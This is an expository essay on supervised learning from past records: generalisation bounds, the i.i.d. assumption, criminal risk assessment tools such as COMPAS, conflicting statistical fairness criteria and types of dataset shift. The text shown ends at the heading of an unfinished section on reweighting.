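# Learning from unjust records: distribution shift, fairness and risk assessment in supervised learning

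## What learning from past records assumes

Supervised learning is the most common way to build a prediction rule by computer. A developer takes past cases with recorded outcomes and selects a rule that closely reproduces those outcomes, hoping it will also work on cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Lenders use such rules to estimate who will repay, hospitals to estimate which patients will need more care, and courts to estimate which defendants police will arrest again. In these uses, the past cases are records that institutions made about people. Conditions may have changed since then, and society may have treated some of those people unjustly. How much either problem undermines the method depends on what the method assumes.

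Prediction from records is much older than computers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a textbook, opens with the astronomer Edmund Halley. In 1693 he used records of births and deaths in the town of Breslau to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and from those odds he worked out a formula for pricing life annuities. He had no theory of why people die at the ages they do, and needed only the pattern in the records and some reason to think it would persist.

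### Fitting a rule to the files

Suppose a court wants to predict re-arrest using its files on 10,000 people whom judges released in earlier years. For each person, the court has features, which are facts available on the day of the decision, such as age and number of prior arrests. It also has a label, the recorded outcome to be predicted, which is 1 if police arrested the person again within two years and 0 if they did not. Real tools start from data in the same form. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the American criminal justice news outlet The Appeal, describes a big spreadsheet that pairs input values with an outcome value.

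A rule f takes a person's features x and returns a prediction f(x) of the label y. For example, a rule might predict re-arrest for everyone under 25 with at least three prior arrests. Fifty possible age limits and twenty arrest cut-offs give 1,000 such rules, and the court has to pick one.

A learning algorithm compares prediction rules using a loss function, which assigns a number to each kind of mistake. The usual choice is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which is a value judgement because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade, a missed fire costs a house worth 3 million, and an owner with a more expensive house may want a different alarm. A court that adopts the usual loss has decided, perhaps without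 noticing, that jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble is as bad as releasing someone whom police arrest again.

The theory then treats each person as a random draw from a distribution, that is, from the probabilities with which combinations of features and outcomes occur in a population. The risk of a rule is its expected loss over that distribution:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

With the simple loss, R(f) is the probability that f gets a randomly chosen person wrong. (This technical sense of "risk" has nothing to do with the risk a defendant may pose.) Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody has the whole population in hand. What the court can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over its n recorded cases:

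R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk from a set H of candidate rules. The court's 1,000 rules make a very small H. At the other extreme, supervised deep learning amounts to ERM over sets of neural networks, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

### The guarantee for a finite set of rules

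A rule can do well on the records by luck. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. A poor archer seldom hits the bullseye, but if enough poor archers try, one of them probably will, and will be picked. In the extreme case, the set of rules is so rich that some rule in it fits the records, whatever they are. Seldin's example is predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If H contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, some rule fits the data without error. If the learner has seen at most half the students, that rule's true error rate is at least 25 percent, because it can do no better than guess on the rest.

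With fewer rules and more cases, luck has less room, and the theory can state how much less. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides, proves the standard result for a finite H. In the version for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − d, every rule f in H satisfies

|R(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ sqrt( (ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / (2n) )

Here |H| is the number of rules, n the number of cases, and d the chance of failure that one is willing to accept.

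The proof starts with a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the chance that the rule's empirical risk differs from its true risk by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). This bound does not apply directly to the rule ERM chooses, because ERM uses the data to choose it. As Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, the choice depends on all the cases together, so the chosen rule's losses on those cases are no longer independent. The proof therefore uses a bound that holds for all the rules at once. The chance that at least one of them misses by more than e is at most the sum of their separate chances, and so at most 2|H|·exp(−2ne²). Setting this last bound equal to d and solving for e gives the formula.

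For the court, |H| is 1,000, n is 10,000, and d can be 0.05. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91 and the logarithm of 40 is 3.69. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00053, and the square root of that is 0.023. So with 95 percent probability, no rule's error rate in the files differs from its error rate in the population by more than 2.3 percentage points. For any one rule, the chance of a larger difference is at most about one in 20,000, so the chance that at least one of the thousand rules has a larger difference is at most about one in twenty. If the winning rule errs on 30 percent of the files, its true error rate lies between 27.7 and 32.3 percent. Its true error rate is also at most 4.6 points higher than that of the best of the thousand, since the winner's error rate in the files can be 2.3 points too low and the best rule's 2.3 points too high.

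The margin grows slowly with the number of rules considered. It would be 1.4 points for a single rule fixed in advance and only 3.0 points for a million rules. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many cases.

The formula is nearly useless for large models. Sutherland calculates that a 100-megabyte neural network, small by current standards, would need about 28 billion cases for the bound to guarantee, with 50% probability, a result within 20 points of the best such network. The number is so large because the bound treats two nearly identical networks as entirely separate chances to do well by luck. Seldin's book derives several sharper bounds, including some for infinite sets of rules. But they all make the same assumption about where new cases come from, and for records about people that assumption matters more than the size of the margin.

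### What the guarantee covers

The result assumes that the recorded cases are independent draws from one distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. Textbooks abbreviate these conditions as "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes in a footnote that independence is typically not satisfied in practice. A court's files may include friends arrested on the same night, or the same man four times, and 10,000 such entries carry less information than entries about 10,000 strangers would. Seldin notes that with dependent data the empirical error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems state, or not at all.

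A failure of the identical-distribution condition is worse, because the records then measure the wrong quantity, and adding cases only makes that measurement more precise. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy can fall sharply even though both are in English.

The theorem requires that training and use share one distribution. People often put this condition as "the world is stationary", which is slightly inaccurate, because stationarity means only that the distribution does not change over time, and the distributions in training and use can also differ for other reasons, such as place. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, observe that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that Boston's data from thirty years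 ago will probably not represent Boston today. Anyone who priced an English annuity from Halley's table assumed that the English died at Breslau's rates. A city can change a good deal and the bound will still hold, provided the joint probabilities of features and outcomes stay the same.

To test a rule, developers usually set aside part of their records, fit the rule to the rest, and measure its error on the part they set aside. This is a sound way to detect a rule that fits the training cases only by chance. But the held-out cases come from the same files, years and police force as the training cases, so a good result on them is no evidence that next year's defendants will resemble last year's.

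The theorem assumes little beyond the two conditions. Mohri calls the model "distribution-free" because the result holds for any fixed distribution. The bound therefore holds for bad records as well as good ones. If the clerks had filled in the outcome column by tossing coins, the theorem would still be true. Every rule would err on about half the files and about half of the clerks' future coin tosses. Similarly, if police arrest people in one district for conduct that they overlook in another, the bound applies to arrests under that practice.

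More data from the same source does not fix wrong labels either. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve, because its labels are human ratings of the candidates and the new ratings repeat the same pattern.

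The theorem also does not establish what anyone should do with a prediction. Seldin remarks that boxers typically do not wear glasses, so boxing reliably predicts reasonable eyesight, but boxing lessons will not improve anyone's sight. Similarly, a judge may have an accurate forecast of missed court dates and still not know whether jail, a text-message reminder or a bus ticket would change the outcome. Once officials act on forecasts, their actions may also change the distribution from which the next cases come.

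### Risk assessment tools

The court in the example is building a risk assessment tool, a formula or model that scores a person's chance of some future event. American justice systems have used risk assessments since at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal, but for decades these were clinical, meaning that a psychologist, social worker or probation officer formed a judgement. Actuarial tools replace that judgement with a statistical formula. In the simplest, an official fills in a checklist and adds up points for things such as prior convictions. Others use regression models or newer machine-learning techniques. When developers choose a checklist's points by fitting them to past outcomes, they are doing supervised learning, so the conditions above apply to the checklist as much as to a neural network.

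Most tools combine court and demographic records with a questionnaire about topics such as work, schooling and family. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Arnold Foundation created for decisions about release before trial, omits the questionnaire. COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now Equivant), began as case-management software for corrections departments, and courts later began using it in sentencing. That history is by itself a reason to ask whether the training data and the cases the tool is used on come from the same distribution.

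According to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, more than 60 jurisdictions used a pretrial tool in the late 2010s, and a quarter of the country's population lived in one of them. These tools predict missed court dates and new arrests. The PSA separately predicts missing court, any arrest and arrest on a violent charge, but many other tools combine the outcomes into one score, so a "high risk" defendant may be someone likely to forget a court date. COMPAS's developers defined recidivism, a return to crime, as re-arrest within two years.

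Judges often see only a category, and the categories are easy to misread. The federal pretrial tool, the PTRA, sorts people into levels 1 to 5. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 percent of people at the highest level are charged with a new offence while on release, though a reader might take level 5 to mean a chance of 80 to 100 percent.

### Measuring a tool's errors

Suppose the court now has a tool that gives each person one of three predicted probabilities of re-arrest, and the court follows 1,000 released people for two years. The numbers are invented but not far from the performance of real tools.

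| Predicted probability | People | Arrested again | Not arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 15 percent | 400 | 60 | 340 |
| Medium: 35 percent | 400 | 140 | 260 |
| High: 50 percent | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The base rate, the share of the whole group who have the outcome, is 30 percent. The tool is calibrated because 15 percent of the people it scores at 15 percent have the outcome, and the scores in the other two rows match the outcome rates in the same way. A tool that scored everyone at 30 percent would also be calibrated, but it would not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

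To turn scores into decisions, the court needs a threshold, the score at or above which it flags a person as high risk. With a threshold of 50 percent, it flags 200 people. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the court flags, here 100 of 700, or 14 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag, 200 of 300, or 67 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 100 of 200, or 50 percent. The false positive rate is only 14 percent even though half the flags are wrong, because the same 100 people are divided by the 700 who were not arrested in the first case and by the 200 who were flagged in the second. Statistical definitions of fairness compare rates like these between groups, so it matters which denominator a speaker has in mind.

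Lower the threshold to 35 percent and the court flags 600 people. It now misses only 20 percent of those whom police arrest again, but the false positive rate rises to 51 percent and the positive predictive value falls to 40. No feature of the data settles which threshold is better. Hardt and Recht derive the rule that minimises expected loss, and when correct predictions cost nothing it comes to this: flag a person whose probability is at least

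cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a missed re-arrest and a needless flag are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed re-arrest is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20 percent, and the court should flag the medium group as well. NACDL argues that the presumption of innocence and the constitutional right to release are reasons to treat a needless flag as the worse mistake. The threshold would then be above 50 percent, and the court should flag nobody in this table. The groups that real tools flag can fall much further below the threshold. According to figures NACDL cites, between 8.6 and 11 percent of the people the PSA flagged for new violent crime were re-arrested on a violent charge within six months.

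The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank people, without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person whom police arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person whom they did not, with a tie counting as half. Counting through the table's 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs gives an AUC of 0.67. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. NACDL reports that the field conventionally treats 0.6 to 0.7 as acceptable and anything above that as good. The AUC does not give the share of predictions that are wrong, which depends on the threshold. The tool in the table has one AUC, but it is wrong 30 percent of the time at the higher threshold and 42 percent at the lower. Flagging nobody would also be wrong 30 percent of the time. NACDL therefore misreads the measure when it infers that even the best tools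 are wrong 30 to 40 percent of the time. The AUC also ignores calibration. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make every stated probability false.

### Three questions

Arguments about risk tools often go astray because the parties are answering different questions.

The discussion so far concerns whether the model predicts the records, that is, the labels as officials write them down. The court can check this by comparing predictions with later files, as long as the distribution does not change.

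Arrest records cannot be used to establish whether a model predicts crime, which is what the court cares about. People commit crimes for which nobody is arrested, and police arrest people who have committed none. NACDL suggests that it may be more accurate to describe the tools as predicting the behaviour of law enforcement. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, single out the choice of label as especially critical, because a bias in the label is guaranteed to pass into the predictions, while a bias in another column may not. A tool can therefore have an excellent AUC for re-arrest but a poor AUC for reoffending, which nobody has measured.

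Even a perfect forecast of conduct doesn't settle whether it is just to act on it. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who knows exactly how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires those above a cut-off. This policy would still penalise people for taking the parental leave that the company offers. Courts face the same difficulty with age. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but that judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason because they regard the young as less to blame.

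## Statistical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Most statistical definitions of fairness require a rate, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups, for example black and white defendants. Researchers have proposed dozens of these definitions, and nearly all belong to one of three families. A tool that satisfies a definition from one family usually violates those from the other two, for arithmetical reasons that have little to do with the tool's design.

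### Three families of criteria

Let A stand for a person's group, Y for the recorded label (1 if police arrest the person again), R for the score and D for the decision (1 if the court flags the person as high risk). A vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the court flags.

Independence requires equal rates of positive decisions for any two groups a and b:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

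Researchers also call independence demographic parity or statistical parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting re-arrest. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections that apply in any setting. A company that hires the same share of applicants from each group satisfies independence even if it chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. And if one group defaults on loans more often than another, independence rules out lending to exactly the people who will repay, even when the lender can predict perfectly who they are.

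Separation requires equal error rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0 this means equal false positive rates. With y = 1 it means equal false negative rates, since the share flagged among people with the outcome is one minus the share missed. Hardt and colleagues call this condition equalised odds. They also propose a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome. In lending, it means people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In a court the favourable outcome is staying free of arrest, so the counterpart is equal false positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies separation, and Hardt and colleagues argue that it therefore gives decision makers a reason to collect better data on groups they predict badly.

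Sufficiency requires a score to have the same meaning in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Calibration within groups is slightly stricter, because it also requires this share to equal r. When a tool gives only a flag or no flag, sufficiency means equal predictive values across groups. Chouldechova calls equal positive predictive values "predictive parity". A score can be calibrated in both groups and still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the flagged members of one group may have higher scores on average than those of the other.

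None of these criteria depends on whether the model uses group membership as a feature. Hardt and colleagues point out that dropping race from the data often achieves little, because a model can reconstruct it from other features.

Empirical risk minimisation favours sufficiency. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that in many settings, training without a fairness constraint produces scores that are roughly calibrated within groups. They also prove that a learned score violates separation and independence more strongly as it approaches the best possible score. Calibration by race may therefore show little more than that a tool fits the records well.

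### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these criteria concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool from Northpointe. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American newsroom ProPublica, that it was biased against black defendants. They began with two petty thefts around Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and COMPAS scored her 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools, and COMPAS scored him 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

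ProPublica's reporters also obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 people, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted any new arrest within two years as recidivism, except for traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court. After they removed people with less than two years of follow-up, 7,214 remained. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag. Their counts for black and white defendants follow, with base rates and shares flagged worked out from the counts.

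| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

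Among people whom police did not arrest again, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those whom police did arrest again, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often. The choice of threshold did not create the gap, since the false positive rate for black defendants was three times that for white defendants when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags. Differences in age and criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people without a new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

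Northpointe replied that false positive and false negative rates were the wrong test. It argued that flagged defendants in both groups should be equally likely to be re-arrested, and the last row of the table shows that they nearly were. The company also reported similar AUCs for the two groups. Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, separately argued that the right test was calibration, and that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova checked the same data and found the scores roughly calibrated by race, with predictive parity at all the higher cut-offs.

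ProPublica had thus shown that COMPAS violated separation, and Northpointe had shown that it came close to satisfying sufficiency. The violation of separation matters to defendants because courts can penalize people for being flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a flagged person receives the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who will not be re-arrested, the gap between the groups' average sentences is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds twelve months, the Broward rates imply that black defendants with no later arrest would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants with no later arrest.

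*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness, and researchers went on to use the Broward file as a standard test for new methods. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that the file is a poor test. The two-year window includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, which have no bearing on release before trial. Follow-up periods also differ between people with and without a new arrest. If people with short follow-up enter the file only when police have arrested them, the recorded base rate is too high. The racial categories are unreliable and treat Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity. A fairer score on this file also does not establish that a court would decide more fairly, since judges often have discretion to ignore the score. These faults are unlikely to account for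 a gap as wide as 45 percent against 23, but they matter a great deal when a paper ranks algorithms by small differences on the file or treats its labels as the truth about crime.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's once base rates differ. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Police will arrest pN of them again. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people whom police will not arrest again gives the false positive rate, FPR:

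FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50 percent, and the tool catches 300 of the 500 people who will be re-arrested. Those 300 must make up 60 percent of its flags, so it flags 500 people and is wrong about 200 of them, or 40 percent of the 500 who will not be re-arrested. In the second group, the base rate is 30 percent, and the tool catches 180 of the 300 people who will be re-arrested. It flags 300 people and is wrong about 120 of them, or 17 percent of the 700 who will not be re-arrested. The flags are equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of re-arrests, but people who will not be re-arrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

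A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. The developer can keep the PPV at 0.6 and flag fewer people in the first group, but the identity implies that the tool will then miss 74 percent of that group's re-arrests, up from 40 percent. Chouldechova finds that in the Broward data the false negative rate for black defendants would similarly have to rise to around 70 percent. Alternatively, the developer can equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. If both groups had the second group's error rates, a flag would mean a 78 percent chance of re-arrest in the first group and 60 percent in the second. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in at least some cases, because allowing even a small difference in PPV leaves much more room to adjust the error rates.

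Under the identity, base rates account for only part of the Broward gap in false positive rates. If PPVs and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants 1.63 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of re-arrests among black defendants than among white defendants, which raises black defendants' false positive rate further.

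Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem that needs no threshold. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning the same for people with the outcome.

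The two balance conditions are versions of separation for scores. The theorem is that no scoring method can satisfy all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

A short argument explains why. Call the average score x among people without the outcome and y among people with it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the average score in a group equals its base rate p:

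(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and 1 − y are not zero, they fix the ratio p/(1 − p), so both groups must have the same base rate. If they are zero, everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, so prediction is perfect. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions, but that score cannot distinguish between people.

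Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to a judge who estimates probabilities without a computer. Relaxing the conditions further can work. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a criterion called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its properties, and is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

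Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend dropping any particular condition. Several later writers have argued that the conflict is less serious than it looks, because some of the criteria are not good tests of fairness.

### Unequal error rates under a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, direct this argument mainly at separation. In the invented example of a court tool with scores of 15, 35 and 50 percent, the false positive rate was 14 percent at a threshold of 50 percent. Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has 200 low, 400 medium and 400 high scores, all calibrated. At the same threshold, its false positive rate is 32 percent (200 of 630). Yet the court applies the same standard to both groups and treats people with the same score alike.

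To bring the second group down to 14 percent, the court would have to leave 55 percent of that group's high scorers unflagged, perhaps choosing them by lottery, while flagging every high scorer in the first group.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and a court with a double standard applies different thresholds to different groups. The false positive rate averages over everyone above and below the threshold, so the rate also depends on how many people in each group are far from the threshold. A group's high rate may mean that it faces a harsher standard, or only that more of its members have high estimated risks.

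Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of re-arrest for a violent offence in the Broward data, where the base rate was 21 percent for black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants. They supposed that the right threshold for detention was 25 percent, equivalent to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. Equal false positive rates would then require thresholds of 31 percent for black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (These two numbers are swapped in the 2018 text, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.) White defendants with risks between 17 and 25 percent would be detained despite falling below the right threshold, while black defendants with risks between 25 and 31 percent would be released despite exceeding it. Because much violent crime takes place between people who know each other, much of the harm from those releases would fall on people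 in black neighbourhoods.

The same data cast doubt on the claim that separation rewards better information, because a developer could meet this criterion by discarding information. The AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poor prediction did not cause the higher false positive rate for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the scores for black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rate for black defendants fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

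A group's false positive rate can also fall while its treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to pursue minor drug offences, mostly among black residents. Suppose this adds 300 people to the first group in the invented court, all of whom have low scores and are not arrested again. The group's false positive rate falls from 100 in 700 to 100 in 1,000, although nobody is better off and 300 more people have a criminal case.

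In a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) claim that enforcing the common definitions of fairness typically leads to Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that some other policy would serve all the decision maker's goals better.

This is a strong case against treating unequal false positive rates as proof of a double standard, but a critic can reject its premises. It assumes that an error does the same harm whoever the defendant is, though Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves allow that detaining black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify different thresholds. It also assumes that the risk estimates are sound, which depends on the labels. People also have reason to care about the false positive rate itself. If a court detains everyone it flags, 45 percent of the black defendants in Broward County who would have stayed free of arrest go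 to jail. That may be unacceptable even if a single threshold explains it.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example in which a predictor that seems perfectly fair violates almost every statistical criterion of fairness, even though base rates are equal.

Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exact proportion to their chances, 10 people in each room get heads. The false positive rate is then 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room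 B. The false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, the positive predictive values are 75 and 60 percent, and the shares of people predicted to get heads are 60 and 50 percent.

Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. Yet it does not use room membership, and no other method could predict better. Hedden concludes that the other ten criteria are not necessary for fairness, because a fair predictor can violate them. The violations again result from infra-marginality. The coins in room A are mostly clear cases and those in room B are mostly close calls, so the predictor makes more mistakes in room B.

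Hedden's conclusion covers only predictions, and a fair prediction can still be used to make an unfair decision. He grants that races, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and influence the features people come to have. He also allows that violating one of the ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness, even though it is not itself unfair.

Critics have replied that the differences between coins and people matter. In a summary of their reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one group of critics accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system, but argues that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. One relevant difference is where the score comes from. The label on a coin gives the true chance for that coin, and nobody could have known more. A risk tool estimates a defendant's chance from other people who gave similar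 answers, and its developer decided which questions to ask. If the questions sort white defendants into clear cases and leave black defendants as close calls, black defendants can object to the choice of questions, while nobody in room B has a similar complaint.

The example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but some philosophers doubt that it is one. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

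Calibration is not sufficient for fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse black applicants. Within each postcode, black and white applicants default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. The bank scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated by race, and it can use them to turn away nearly all black applicants, including many whose income and credit history would have shown that they were creditworthy. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood.

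Calibration also depends on which groups an auditor compares. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race in the Broward data, but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 had a new arrest, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. A black woman with that score belongs to several groups in which it corresponds to different rates of new arrest. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated within every group that an auditor could define. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, which improves calibration by explicitly taking sex into account, though many people would prefer a court to ignore it.

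### What the label leaves out

Separation and sufficiency both compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which for COMPAS are re-arrests rather than offences. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. She warns that tests like hers may mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

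Suppose, for example, that 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend. Police arrest 240 of the reoffenders in the first group, where patrols are heavy, and 120 in the second. A model that predicts arrest perfectly makes no errors against the records, so it satisfies separation, predictive parity and calibration together, which the impossibility theorem allows when prediction is perfect. But it flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in the first group and 40 percent of those in the second, for the same conduct.

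Independence can be checked without labels, and the check would show a difference here, because the model flags 24 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other. But those figures would be the same if the first group really had committed twice as many crimes and police had caught everyone. Hardt and colleagues call all such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of the label, the prediction and the group. They prove that situations with different underlying causes, which people might judge very differently, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious criterion can distinguish them.

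Correct labels would not remove the problem entirely. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination helped produce the different re-arrest rates in Broward County, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm or its training data unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns. Error rates cannot settle whether they are right, because the rates would be the same whatever had caused the pattern.

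## Kinds of difference between training data and the world

Fairness criteria, like the guarantee for ERM, describe how a tool performs on one distribution. A court that finds equal error rates in its old files does not know whether the rates will be equal among next year's defendants, because that depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

### Two ways to split a distribution

The probability of a combination of features x and label y can be split in two ways:

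P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the court's case, P(x) is the mix of defendants by features such as age and prior arrests, and P(y|x) is the chance of re-arrest for a defendant with given features. In the other split, P(y) is the base rate of re-arrest, and P(x|y) is the mix of features among defendants with each outcome, such as the share of re-arrested defendants who are under 25.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariates" is another word for features.) Suppose a university opens in the county and the court begins to see more defendants under 25. If a 22-year-old with two prior arrests is as likely to be re-arrested as before, only the mix of defendants has changed.

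Under prior shift, also called label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. In a recession, for example, the re-arrest rate might rise from 30 to 40 percent, while the distribution of ages and records stays the same both among people who are re-arrested and among people who are not.

Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. If police stop arresting people for possessing cannabis, someone with three arrests for possession becomes much less likely to be arrested again, while someone with three arrests for burglary does not.

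Under prior shift, P(x|y) stays fixed, so by Bayes' rule a change in the base rate multiplies every defendant's odds of re-arrest by the same factor. In the recession example the factor is 1.56, which raises a 15 percent chance to 22 percent and a 50 percent chance to 61 percent. Prior shift therefore changes P(y|x) too, but only by scaling the odds uniformly. This is a natural assumption in medicine, where a disease causes the symptoms and an epidemic can make more people ill without changing those symptoms. It is less natural in a court, where the features come before the outcome and a recession may affect some defendants far more than others.

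Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, in which both P(x) and P(y|x) change, as more common than not in health care. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers a separate statistical test for each of the four parts, so developers can compare the sizes of the changes.

### Reweighting the old cases

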